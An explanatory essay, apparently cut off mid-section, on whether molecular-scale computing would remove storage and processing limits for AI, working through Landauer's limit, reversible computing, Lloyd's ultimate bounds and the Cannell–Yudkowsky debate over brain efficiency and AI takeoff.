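# Whether nanotechnology-based computing would remove storage and processing limits on future AI systems

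## The claim, and what an AI system needs from its hardware

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices with parts a few nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or about ten atoms in a row, so a computer with parts that small would be close to the smallest possible with ordinary matter. Opiteck, Goldhaber-Gordon and Ellenbogen (1996) reviewed such designs for the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, and expected electronic versions to pack their components up to 10,000 times more densely than the smallest microcomputers of the day. The alternatives to electronic designs were mechanical, chemical and quantum ones.

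AI systems use very large amounts of storage and processing. Some technologists argue that computers built at the scale of molecules would provide so much of both that neither would limit AI any longer. How plausible this is depends on how much storage and processing they promise, and different supporters have promised different amounts.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim has three versions, from mildest to strongest. The cheapness claim is that molecular hardware would cut the cost, size and energy use of computing by many factors of ten. The bottleneck claim is that hardware would become so plentiful that something else, such as training data or the time experiments take, would limit what AI systems can do. The no-limit claim is that storage and processing would have no ceiling.

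Engineers could establish the cheapness claim by building the machine and pricing it. The bottleneck claim also depends on how much computing AI developers could put to good use. A millionfold gain in hardware would remove the bottleneck only if useful demand grew by less than a millionfold. Physics gives strong reason to doubt the no-limit claim. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, showed that a device's energy limits its speed, and that the number of independent ways in which its parts can vary limits the information it can process. He calculated finite bounds for a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre.

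The usual starting point is the physicist Richard Feynman's December 1959 talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). He found "nothing that I can see in the physical laws" to stop computer elements from becoming enormously smaller. He noted that a machine with the abilities of a brain, made from 1959 parts, might be the size of the Pentagon. It could use up the world's germanium, would need a power utility to run it, and would be slow because signals crossing it could travel no faster than light. Smaller parts ease all of these problems, which is the basis for the claim that nanotechnology would make computing cheap.

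Feynman leaned towards the bottleneck claim on two points. He thought that computers with millions of times as many elements could make judgments and choose their own methods of calculation, as if they mainly lacked enough elements. He also remarked that a machine that wrote small enough would never need to erase, since it could throw the used material away. He estimated that 24 million books come to about 10^15 bits, which would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide at 100 atoms per bit.

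In *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric Drexler, who developed the idea of building machines molecule by molecule, proposed manufacturing systems that would make their products "quickly, inexpensively, and on a large scale". The book also has a section on cooling and computational capacity, and an appendix on whether device performance has objective physical limits. His earlier popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), covered a wider range of topics. It used a less conservative standard of proof, according to notes of a conversation with him from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015). He said that even in that book he had not meant that his "universal assembler", a hypothetical molecular builder, could be universal in the strong sense. The 1986 book is best placed somewhere between the cheapness claim and the bottleneck claim.

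Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two later advocates of Drexler's programme, picked computers as the product for which its value is most obvious. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), they wrote that hardware "may be pushed to its utmost limits" if engineers can put atoms where they want them, which implies that limits exist. Their argument about price rests on self-replication. In MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997), Merkle pointed out that potatoes are intricate molecular machinery yet cost less than a dollar a pound, because a potato can make more potatoes. A factory able to copy itself should bring other goods down to farm prices too. One example in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* is a one-kilogram memory that holds moles of bits, a mole being about 6 × 10^23. If such a memory sold at the price of potatoes, the claim that nanotechnology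 makes computing cheap would be hard to tell apart from the claim that it removes the bottleneck, at least for storage.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil defends the bottleneck claim. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computation per dollar had grown a trillionfold over the past century, unaffected by depression or war. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that machine intelligence will overtake ours "because of the continuing acceleration of information-based technologies" and because machines can share what they know instantly. He thus treats better hardware as a large part of what makes machines intelligent, a much stronger claim than that hardware will be cheap. He too discusses ultimate limits, but a review of the book on the website Fourmilab observes that its speculative physics, such as black-hole computers, comes in mainly at that point and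 that the central forecast does not need it.

None of these writers, then, argues for the no-limit claim.

### Which nanotechnology

The word "nanotechnology" is also a problem, because ordinary chips already qualify. Live Science's *How small can a transistor get?*, published in September 2026, links to a report that IBM has made the first "sub-1nm" chip, with 100 billion transistors in the space of a fingernail. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches from which chips are made. If a fingernail covers about one square centimetre and the transistors lie in a single layer, each has about 1,000 square nanometres, a patch about 30 nanometres on a side. That is nanoscale, but much larger than one nanometre. "Sub-1nm" is the name of a process node, a generation of chip-making, and such names stopped matching the size of any feature long ago.

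One possible meaning of nanotechnology-based computing is silicon scaling, which means making the same kind of chip in much the same way but with smaller or more tightly packed transistors. Manufacturers do this by lithography, projecting a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer to mark out the circuit. Feynman had asked for wires 10 to 100 atoms thick and circuits a few hundred nanometres across, and lithography has brought silicon most of the way to those sizes. *Still Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a retrospective on his talk in Optics & Photonics News, judged that its predictions had mostly come true and in some cases been exceeded.

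Others mean nanomaterial devices, in which carbon nanotubes, single molecules or magnetic nanoparticles replace silicon or a disk's coating. Researchers have made such parts for decades but have struggled to turn them into products. In 1999 the computer architect Philip Kuekes, who had just built a molecular logic gate with Stanley Williams and James Heath, hoped for a prototype molecular computer in five years and a commercial product in ten. ITPro's *Nanotechnology* later noted that this had not happened on schedule.

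Drexler and Merkle have in mind atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed method that would put every atom of a product where the design calls for it. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) suggested starting with designed proteins and working up to molecular machinery that positions reactive chemical groups one at a time. This was appealing because it would avoid the obstacles facing conventional microtechnology, which uses light or chemicals to act on enormous numbers of atoms at once. No factory of this kind exists. *Nanosystems* is about this possibility, and *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* opens by distinguishing it from the nanotubes and chip plants that a materials scientist would think of first.

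Evidence about one of these technologies can be of very little use in judging another. IBM's chip shows that silicon can be scaled further, but not whether a molecular arm could ever build a processor. Merkle's own forecast combined the two. According to MIT Technology Review, he reasoned from fifty years of falling prices for relays, vacuum tubes and chips that the trend could stay on schedule only if molecular manufacturing arrived by about 2010 or 2020. He also warned that no law guaranteed the schedule. Both dates have passed without molecular manufacturing, and chip-makers still use lithography.

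### What an AI system draws on

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with text. It processes text in tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. The reference model here has one trillion parameters of one byte each and uses all of them for every token. Its weights fill one terabyte (10^12 bytes). Each parameter is used in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so one token requires about 2 × 10^12 floating-point operations (FLOPs). The rate of computation is measured in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). Many real models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the operations per token but not the memory the weights occupy.

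Such a system draws on five things:

- Operations per second set how fast the arithmetic can go.
- Memory capacity is the number of bytes that the machine can keep within quick reach of its processors. The reference model needs a terabyte for its weights, and more for its working notes on the text so far.
- Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can travel between memory and processor.
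- Long-term storage keeps training text, spare copies and records when nobody is using them, and it can afford to be slow.
- Energy pays for every operation and every bit moved, and nearly all of it ends as heat that the machine must get rid of.

Increasing one of these does not increase the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine performs 10^15 operations per second and reads 10 terabytes per second from memory. The arithmetic for one token takes 2 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 100 milliseconds. The machine therefore produces ten tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle 98 per cent of the time. Making its processors a thousand times faster would not increase its output.

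Operators can partly work around this by fetching each weight once and applying it to many users' tokens together. With 50 users, the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights, 100 milliseconds, so neither the processor nor the memory sits idle. This makes the service cheaper, but it does not speed up a single long chain of reasoning, because the model must finish each token before starting the next.

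Even designs that assume perfect control over atoms can offer high capacity without high bandwidth. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, compared two hypothetical mechanical memories. Blocks of tiny sliding rods would hold about 10^7 bits per cubic micron, with access at 10^10 bits per second. A spooled molecular tape would hold a thousand times as much in the same space, but access would be ten times slower. The reference model's 8 × 10^12 bits would fit on that tape in a cube about nine microns wide, slightly wider than a red blood cell. If the access speed is that of a single reading head, one pass through the weights would take over two hours, and each token requires a full pass. Generating ten tokens a second would then require 80,000 heads working in parallel.

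The same applies to energy. At one picojoule (10^-12 joules) per operation, the arithmetic for a token uses 2 joules. If moving a bit also takes a picojoule, fetching the weights for that token uses 8 joules. Making the arithmetic ten times more efficient would reduce the total from 10 joules to 8.2. Packing the parts more tightly does not help with heat either. According to Freitas's summary, Drexler's mechanical processor gives off about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, so a solid cubic centimetre of these processors would give off a megawatt of heat.

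Training a model takes far more computing than answering a question with it. The reference training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025. No comparable estimate appears to have been published for the closed frontier models of 2026, so this figure may well be too low for the newest systems. One machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 16,000 years for the run. A hundred thousand of them would need 58 days if they never waited for one another. In practice they do wait, because they have to keep combining their results over the interconnect, the links that carry bits between them. At a picojoule per operation, the run would use about 140 gigawatt-hours, or a steady 100 megawatts for 58 days.

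The run is much less demanding on storage. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as using the model does, since the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. At that rate, the run would train the reference model on about 80 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, the text would take up about 330 terabytes.

In MIT Technology Review in 1997, Merkle expected a storage device the size of a sugar cube to hold more than 10^20 bytes, and a computer of the same size to perform 10^18 instructions per second. The storage device would have room for 100 million copies of the reference model, or 300,000 copies of the training text. If one instruction counts as one operation, the computer would need 16 years for the reference training run, while a thousand such computers could finish it in six days. Those thousand computers would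 need 16 years for a run a thousand times larger, and whether anyone would want that run depends on what the extra training would achieve.

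## What physics allows

Better engineering could reduce most sources of heat in a computer, but it cannot eliminate the heat from erasing information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a machine must release a minimum amount of heat for every bit it erases, however well it is built.

### The heat from erasing a bit

Suppose that a memory cell holds one bit, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in: S = k ln W, where W is the number of states and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The cell might be in either of two states, so its entropy is k ln 2. After a reset to 0 it can be in only one state, and its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain entropy by absorbing heat, and at temperature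 T each unit of entropy takes T units of heat. The reset must therefore release at least

kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

The Landauer limit is the minimum heat released by erasing a bit from a memory cell, whatever the cell is made of. It also applies to any other step whose input can't be worked out from its output. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Ordinary chips contain many such gates.

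Cooling the computer does not reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 kelvin the minimum for the computer itself is a hundred times lower than at room temperature, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even an ideal refrigerator uses enough energy to cancel the saving.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes an experiment that tested the limit on a single bit. The bit was a silica bead, two microns across, in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points a micron apart, which created two traps with an energy barrier between them. The bead represented 0 when it was in the left trap and 1 when it was in the right.

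To erase the bit, the researchers first dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. The natural unit of thermal energy, kT, is about 4 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. They then slid the cell of water sideways so that the water's drag pushed the bead to the left, whichever side it had started on. Finally, they raised the barrier again. The bead finished in the correct trap in at most about 95 per cent of runs. They used the drag force and the bead's filmed path to calculate the heat, which they averaged over a few hundred runs at each setting.

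Slower erasures released less heat. The average was close to kT ln 2 plus 8.15 kT divided by the length of the push in seconds, so a ten-second push released about 1.5 kT. When the researchers fitted a curve without assuming Landauer's value, they got 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, against 0.693 kT in theory. Each measurement was uncertain by about 0.15 kT and excluded the heat from changing the barrier, which was about 10 per cent of the limit in simulations. The limit applies only to the average, and some single runs released less heat because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead in the right direction.

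In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer used a different apparatus, which tracked a particle and applied forces to it as if it sat between two real traps. Bérut and colleagues report that two independent experiments confirmed their result. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an apparent exception, in which erasure took less energy than kT ln 2. The two traps in that experiment were unequal, so 0 and 1 did not start with the same entropy, whereas the derivation assumes that they do.

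All these experiments count only the heat from the particle. The laser in the bead experiment ran at 15 milliwatts or more, so in ten seconds it used about 5 × 10^19 times the Landauer limit. Jun and colleagues likewise left out the camera, the computer and the lighting. The experiments are good evidence that the limit is correct, but they do not show that a whole machine could get near it.

### Why a reliable switch costs more

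A bit that fails once in twenty erasures is too unreliable for a computer. A higher energy barrier makes it more reliable. In simulations that Bérut and colleagues cite, about 94 per cent of erasures succeeded with a barrier of 8 kT and 99 per cent with 15 kT, but chips need a far lower error rate. The chance that random thermal motion supplies an energy E is roughly e^(-E/kT). If each operation in the reference training run involves 1,000 bits, there are 5 × 10^29 opportunities for an error in the run. The expected number of errors is below one only if E is at least kT ln(5 × 10^29), or about 68 kT, which is about 100 times the Landauer limit.

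That calculation is rough because it ignores error correction and circuit details. But Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* gave a similar figure in 2022, estimating that it would be hard to get even a very efficient future silicon chip below about 100 times the limit.

In principle a machine could recover the energy of the barrier after each switch, but ordinary chips do not. They represent a 1 by charge on a tiny capacitor and change it to a 0 by draining the charge, which turns all of the stored energy into heat. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) puts the capacitance of a "5 nm" generation transistor at about 0.1 femtofarads and its loss at about 10^-16 joules per operation, or about 35,000 times the Landauer limit. Scientific American gave a figure of a few thousand times the limit, lower by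 about a factor of ten. If reliable switching of this kind requires at least 100 times the limit, transistors could still improve by a factor of between a few tens and 350. Wires also use energy, which is a separate problem.

### The fastest and the fullest computer

Energy also limits speed. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a quantum system whose average energy is E above its lowest state takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The system can therefore take at most 2E/πħ steps a second, or about 10^15 for one electronvolt, which is about the energy of a chemical bond. Adding processors does not raise this limit unless it also adds energy. If a thousand processors equally share the energy that one had, the maximum speed of each is a thousand times lower, and their maximum combined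 number of steps a second stays the same.

According to the computer scientist Michael Frank in *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering*, parts at room temperature cannot switch more than about 8.7 trillion times a second, which is less than 3,000 times the rate of a 3-gigahertz chip. At 100 trillion switches a second, the machine's moving parts, even if they were only electrons, would have an effective temperature of about 3,500 kelvin. The designer would have to isolate them from the solid material around them to keep that material from melting.

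The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information a sphere can hold. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only black holes are known to reach the limit. According to Frank's *Physical Limits of Computing*, a machine one metre in radius that reached it would be a black hole with about the mass of Saturn.

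Lloyd found a tighter limit for his one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". He treated all its mass as energy, using E = mc², and applied the Margolus–Levitin theorem to get 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. For memory, he counted the possible states of radiation with the same energy in a litre and got 2.1 × 10^31 bits. At 1,000 bit operations per FLOP, this machine would finish the reference training run in about 10^-21 seconds.

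Lloyd did not present his hypothetical computer as a design. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, which he compared to a thermonuclear explosion. His calculation assumes complete control over that plasma, which nobody knows how to achieve. Even with only one error in every 10^10 operations, the machine would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts to correct its errors, about the output of the Sun.

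He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each of about 10^25 atomic nuclei and 10^15 operations per bit per second. That comes to 10^40 operations a second, about a fifty-billionth of the laptop's speed. Getting data in and out would be hard, because reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits a second would take about 3,000 years. The machine would therefore need an enormous number of parallel connections.

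For storage that has to be stable and readable, Frank set a lower ceiling. He calculated that the atoms in solid copper have only about 0.5 to 1.5 bits of variation per cubic ångström, which is about the volume of a hydrogen atom. In a draft from about 2002, he wrote that he would be surprised if anyone stored more than about 10 bits per cubic ångström within a century. One bit per cubic ångström would put 10^24 bits in a cubic centimetre, enough for 125 billion copies of the reference model. Merkle's sugar-cube memory, at more than 10^20 bytes, would need only about a thousandth of that density. Physics therefore leaves plenty of room for molecular storage, though not unlimited room.

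### Heat, distance and errors

Practical machines run into other limits long before these. A computer makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Doubling the width of a cube gives it eight times the volume and four times the surface, so each square centimetre has to pass twice as much heat. Drexler's mechanical processors would give off about 10^12 watts per cubic metre. If a cooling system could remove 100 watts from each square centimetre, a solid cube of these processors could be at most six microns wide. Channels of coolant inside a larger block would help, but they take up space, and the coolant still has to carry all the heat out. Frank concluded that heat limits the number of devices in an enclosure far more than their size does.

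Distance causes delay because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. In a chip that runs at three clock cycles per nanosecond, a signal can travel at most 10 centimetres per cycle. Crossing a data centre 300 metres long takes at least a microsecond, or 3,000 cycles. In Lloyd's laptop, a bit could flip about 10^10 times while light crossed the machine once, so nearly all of its work would have to proceed in parallel. Work that must happen in sequence, such as generating one token after another, benefits much less from a large machine than the machine's total speed suggests.

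Packing the parts closer together shortens signal delays. Once the parts are as small as atoms allow, packing them closer means stacking them in three dimensions. But a thick stack is harder to cool than a flat layout, so a design that reduces delay tends to make the heat problem worse.

The choice of signal also affects how dense interconnect can be. Frank considered a computer with nanometre-sized parts that had to pass 10^11 bits a second through every square nanometre. Light could carry that much only at about a megawatt per square centimetre, equivalent to the glow of an object at 14,000 kelvin, which would melt the computer. Electrons or atoms carrying one bit per cubic nanometre would need to move at only 100 metres a second, so his calculation rules out only light for the densest interconnect.

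Errors increase the energy a computation uses, and the increase grows with the length of the computation. Reilly and Lloyd explain that an operation that goes wrong with probability ε adds roughly ε log(1/ε) of entropy to the bit. With one error per million operations, that is about 0.00002 bits per operation. Error correction has to move this entropy out of the machine, which takes kT ln 2 of energy per bit. The machine could keep a record of its errors instead of erasing it, but the record would fill more and more memory. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out that preparing blank memory also takes energy, and that a computer can appear to use almost none if this energy isn't counted.

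### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasure, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can run this way. This approach, called reversible computing, uses gates that keep enough information to recover their inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs, X, Y and Z. It leaves X and Y unchanged and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts as 0, it ends as X AND Y. Because X and Y are unchanged, applying the gate again returns Z to 0.

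A program made of such gates leaves behind a trail of intermediate results. Erasing them would bring back the heat, and keeping them all would fill the memory. Bennett's method avoids both:

1. Run the program forwards, and keep every intermediate result in memory that was blank at the start.
2. Copy the answer into another piece of blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which turns all the intermediate results back into blanks.

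The machine now has the answer, its original input and clean memory for the next job. Frank illustrated the principle with a ten-kilobyte file. To someone who cannot decode the file, its 80,000 bits are effectively random, and deleting them must release at least 80,000 times kT ln 2 as heat. If the file contains the digits of π, its owner can remove it by running the calculation of π in reverse, and that minimum no longer applies.

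*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews some direct experimental evidence for this. Researchers moved charge across a resistor and found that when the transfer erased no information, it could dissipate much less than kT ln 2.

Reversible circuits still lose energy to electrical resistance, though they lose less when they run more slowly. Suppose a circuit charges a capacitor C to a voltage V through a resistance R. If it applies the full voltage at once, it loses ½CV² as heat. If it raises the voltage steadily over a time t much longer than RC, the current is CV/t and the loss is about CV² × RC/t. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. The circuit can then return the energy on the capacitor to the power supply just as gradually.

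A machine that runs ten times slower needs ten times as many devices to do the same work in the same time, but it gives off only a tenth as much heat in total. Leakage limits this saving. Transistors lose a little energy the whole time they are powered, so a slower step leaks more. If a step of duration t loses A/t to resistance and Lt to leakage, the total loss is lowest when t is the square root of A/L, and slower steps lose more energy.

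Saving memory takes extra steps. For a program split into 1,024 segments, the simple method runs 1,024 segments forwards and nearly as many backwards, and stores up to 1,024 results at once. Bennett later found a method that stores fewer. The machine runs the first half of the program, then the second, and then undoes the first to free its memory, and it handles each half in the same way. This method never stores more than 11 results at once, but it runs 59,049 segments, 58 times as many as the ordinary program. Reilly and Lloyd describe the extra memory as only a constant factor, but under this schedule it grows slowly as the program gets longer. The best schedule is still a research question, which *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) addresses.

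*RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing low-loss versions of ordinary circuits, notes that the low-loss versions generally need several carefully timed power signals, more area and often more devices. If one of them erases a bit, it loses the full switching energy, CV², not just kT ln 2. A mostly reversible chip could therefore lose much of its advantage through a small number of erasures.

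### Frank's projections and the doubts about them

Frank is among the best-known advocates of reversible computing. Around 2002 he extrapolated the chip industry's targets and found that the energy needed to switch a transistor would approach the Landauer limit shortly after 2035. A conventional 100-watt computer could then perform at most 3.5 × 10^22 irreversible bit operations a second, and only reversible designs could do more with the same power. In 2003 he projected that by mid-century or earlier, reversible machines would be thousands of times more cost-effective than conventional ones for most demanding general-purpose work.

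The mid-2030s date now looks early. By Reilly and Lloyd's figure, switching energy is 35,000 times the limit, and it would have to halve about every eight or nine months to reach the limit by then. The projected advantage also depends on a cheap reversible machine that nobody has built, although *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have made test chips.

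Frank himself listed some of the obstacles. The parts of a reversible computer have to stay in step, and in an early clockless design based on colliding balls, small timing errors would have grown into chaos. A clock would fix this, but it must waste almost no energy itself. When Frank wrote, nobody had shown in detail that a large machine, including its clock, could dissipate less than kT per operation. The power supply must also waste little energy. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and the saving comes from the supply recovering most of it. A supply that recovered 90 per cent would limit the saving to a factor of ten, however good the chip was.

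The researcher Warren Smith conjectured that any machine able to compute using less than kT of energy per operation must have some fatal overhead, such as parts that it can use only once. Frank replied that no sceptic had proved this or even made a convincing case for it, and he left the question open. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large AI processor, rejected reversible logic because it takes up too much space. It cites a Vaire Computing design with a resonator 34 microns across. One such resonator covers the area of about 900,000 transistors at the density worked out earlier for IBM's newest chip, 1,000 square nanometres per transistor.

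James Crutchfield and Kyle Ray proposed a way to run reversible steps fast, which would store information in the momentum of a current as well as its position. Scientific American reported that, in their simulations, a superconducting circuit swapped two bits in under 15 nanoseconds at liquid-helium temperature. Crutchfield expected full microprocessors by 2030 and eventual energy savings of a thousandfold or more. Frank praised the theory but said such approaches were "still a long way from becoming a practical technology". Frank's caution seems better supported, since the result was a simulation of a single operation.

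### The energy bill for a training run

The reference training run shows how much room these limits leave. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, takes 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for AI hardware in 2026, allowing for the energy that real systems spend on moving data and cooling. That matches the picojoule per operation assumed earlier, at which the run's 5 × 10^26 FLOP use about 140 gigawatt-hours. The efficiency figure comes from a single-author preprint that relies on manufacturers' figures. Nvidia's B200 chip has a peak efficiency of about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers, which would reduce the run's energy use to 35 gigawatt-hours if a real run could sustain it.

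Comparing this with the Landauer limit requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. Multiplying two numbers takes many logic gates, and the count depends on the precision and the circuit. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the run erases 5 × 10^29 bits. At the limit of 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, this takes about 1.4 × 10^9 joules, or 400 kilowatt-hours, roughly the energy in five or six full charges of an electric car. A machine drawing 100 watts could finish the run in about 170 days. The run would take 40 kilowatt-hours if each operation erased 100 bits, and 4,000 kilowatt-hours if each erased 10,000.

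The run's 140 gigawatt-hours is about 350,000 times the 400 kilowatt-hours it would use at the Landauer limit. Conventional logic probably could not close all of that gap. If reliable switching needs 100 times the Landauer limit, the run would use 40 megawatt-hours, a reduction by a factor of about 3,500.

A reversible machine could in principle use less energy than either figure. With one error per million bit operations, correcting the errors would take at least 9 watt-hours. If the machine also needed 58 times as many steps, as in the memory-saving schedule, the total would be about half a kilowatt-hour, before losses from resistance or leakage. Nobody knows how large those losses would be in a complete machine.

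Even a conventional computer operating at the Landauer limit would need substantial energy for much larger runs. A run a million times larger than the reference run would need about 400 gigawatt-hours on such a computer, nearly three times what the reference run needs today.

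## Whether the brain and today's chips are already near the practical limits

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and engineers often use it to judge how good a computer could be. People began to dispute how close it comes to the physical limits because of the debate over AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last years or decades. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), the programmer Jacob Cannell described a fast takeoff, or "foom", as a jump from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days.

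Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, started the argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature, because nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again.

Cannell made the opposite case in *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain is a million times worse than the practical limit, he reasoned, hardware could improve by a factor of a million after AI had matched the brain. That would take about two decades at the usual pace, and AI systems that designed chips might do it much faster. If the brain is already close to the limit, most of the possible gains will have been made by the time a computer matches it, and takeoff should be slower. He added in the discussion under *$250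 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) that his analysis makes nanotechnology an unlikely source of a sudden large gain.

### Cannell's model of a wire

Cannell began with wires, because they use most of the energy in a densely packed chip. He treated a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron with one electronvolt of energy. Each tile passes a bit to the next, and he assumed that it turns the energy of one bit into heat each time. The Landauer limit is about 0.018 electronvolts, but thermal noise would corrupt a bit with so little energy. He therefore used one electronvolt for a reliable bit, and 0.1 electronvolts where other circuits could correct frequent errors.

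A millimetre of wire has a million tiles. At one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules) per tile, sending a bit takes 160 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), which Cannell rounded to 100. At 0.1 electronvolts per tile, it takes about 10 femtojoules. He found this an excellent fit to real chips, and one of the measured links he cited used 40.4 femtojoules.

His estimate of the energy needed for a reliable bit may even be slightly low. He gave the error rate at one electronvolt as one in 10^25, but the formula e^(-E/kT) gives about one in 6 × 10^16 at room temperature. An error rate of one in 10^25 would require about 1.5 electronvolts.

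### His estimates for the brain and for a 2021 chip

The brain's nerve fibres have a total length of about a million kilometres. If each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, sending those signals reliably takes at least about one watt under Cannell's model.

He then estimated the energy used by synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A synapse scales an incoming signal by its own strength, which Cannell treated as a multiplication with about 8 bits of precision, or 256 levels. The signal consists of charged particles, and a signal of N particles varies at random by about √N. To tell 256 levels apart, a synapse therefore needs about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell used 100,000, at just under 0.1 electronvolts each, and got a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. He put the brain's actual power at 10 watts and concluded that the brain was within about a factor of ten of the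 limit for a computer of its size.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and pointed out in the discussion of the prize that one signal across a synapse uses about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, and that pumping each of them back wastes energy. He could not see how such a system could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell replied that the particles give the synapse its precision. That is reasonable if synapses need 8 bits of precision, but measurements Cannell cited showed about 5 bits in one part of the brain. Five bits, or 32 levels, takes only about 1,000 particles, so the minimum energy would be 64 times lower. Cannell argued that a minority of very precise synapses dominates the average, which would be hard to check without measuring many more synapses.

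For computers, Cannell considered the graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains and runs most large AI models. He estimated that a 2021 GPU used a few hundred electronvolts for each transistor switch, which is around 10,000 times the Landauer limit and between the two estimates given earlier. If a reliable switch needs one electronvolt, energy use could improve by a factor of about 100. But each switch also needs perhaps ten tiles of wire, which reduces the possible improvement to a factor of about ten. He expected chip-makers to fit 100 times as many transistors into the same area while improving energy use by less than a factor of ten, so that many of the transistors would have to stay switched off to avoid overheating.

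He applied the same reasoning to speed. A machine as efficient as the brain would use 10 watts at a thousand steps a second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. On this view, hardware could run much faster than the brain only by using proportionally more power.

### Whether moving a bit has to cost energy

A writer using the name DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but no minimum per millimetre for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and slowing it down could recover the energy used to set it moving.

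DaemonicSigil also rejected the one-electronvolt figure, because a machine could in principle recover all of that energy except the Landauer minimum, which is about 50 times smaller. Cannell had cited Frank for the higher figure, but Frank assumed that all the energy was lost only for one part of his argument, and then explained how to avoid that loss.

The third objection was to the synapse estimate. Cannell's figures imply that an 8-bit analogue multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts. DaemonicSigil calculated that a digital one needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, because it has to erase at most the 16 bits of its two inputs. Cannell called this nonsense because it leaves out the multiplier's design and wiring. An ordinary multiplier contains many gates that erase intermediate results, so the lower figure applies only to a reversible one.

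Two kinds of wire that waste little energy already exist. Light can carry bits with almost no loss along the way, and superconducting wires have no resistance to a steady current. Cannell had dismissed light for short links because its wavelength is about a thousand times that of the electrons in a chip, and had dismissed superconductors as impractical. DaemonicSigil accepted the point about light but not the one about superconductors, some of which work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Both objections were judgments about engineering, which a future inventor might overturn, and DaemonicSigil thought it misleading to present them as thermodynamics.

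### What sets the energy of a real wire

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's analysis impressive but could not assess it himself, so in April 2023 he offered the prize for checking it. He announced four winners that July in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). One winner, Steven Byrnes, has a doctorate in physics and used the standard theory of wires instead of the tiles.

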